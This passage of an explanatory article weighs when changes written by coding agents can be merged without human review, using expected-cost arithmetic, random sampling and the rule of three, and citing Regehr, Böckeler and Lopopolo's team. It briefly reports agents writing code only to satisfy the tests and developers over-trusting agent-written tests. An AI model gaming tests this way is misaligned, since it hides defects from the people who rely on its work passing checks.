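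When review time is limited, reading one change means leaving another unread, so the team should choose the changes with the largest expected saving per hour. If an hour of review costs $100, the invented login change saves $1,500 per hour and the dependency update saves $12. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

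### Merging without a human reviewer

Regehr would let agents do much less work unsupervised than Lopopolo's team does. In March 2026, he argued that agents can't be trusted with any important choice that the checks leave open. Because security, modularity, maintainability and readability are hard to measure, he considered agents' code generally unsuitable where those properties matter. One agent had given him an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel tasks in a program that runs only one task at a time. He knows of no easy way to detect automatically that this mechanism was unnecessary.

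Böckeler argues in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* that good checks should direct human input to where it matters most, and need not eliminate it. In her view, neither deterministic checks nor model reviewers reliably catch a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. She also thinks that many people who give agents a lot of freedom put too much faith in tests the agents wrote.

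Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of software involved. If a page in an internal trial breaks, users notice and an agent can repair it the same day. A security flaw or a silent compiler error may do damage before anyone notices it. The claim that mistakes are easy to correct fits the first case much better than the second.

Lopopolo's team and Regehr also differ about maintainability. The team relies on linters and constant cleanup to keep a million lines of code in order, while Regehr doubts that existing measures of modularity would give agents useful feedback. Davis and colleagues' project supports the team's approach to some extent, because its owner added deterministic checks for several structural problems. But five months at OpenAI and 12 weeks in that project are too short to show how hard the code will be to change in later years. Agents have improved since Regehr wrote,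 so they probably violate these properties less often, but that doesn't make the properties easier to measure.

A team can get some evidence from its own work by having people review a random sample of the changes it would otherwise merge unread. Passing the usual checks is not enough, because agents that write code only to satisfy the tests pass them too. The reviewers should first agree on what counts as a violation, because maintainers can disagree even about patches their own projects have merged. The share of sampled changes in which the reviewers find a violation estimates *p* × *r*, so the team doesn't need to know *p* and *r* separately.

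For the invented dependency update, a $50 review is worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of reviews find a $2,000 problem. By the rule of three, 120 reviews in a row without a finding would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5%. For the login change, the threshold is 0.1%, and reaching the same confidence would take about 3,000 reviews in a row without a finding. Few teams change their login code that often, so most would have to keep reviewing it.
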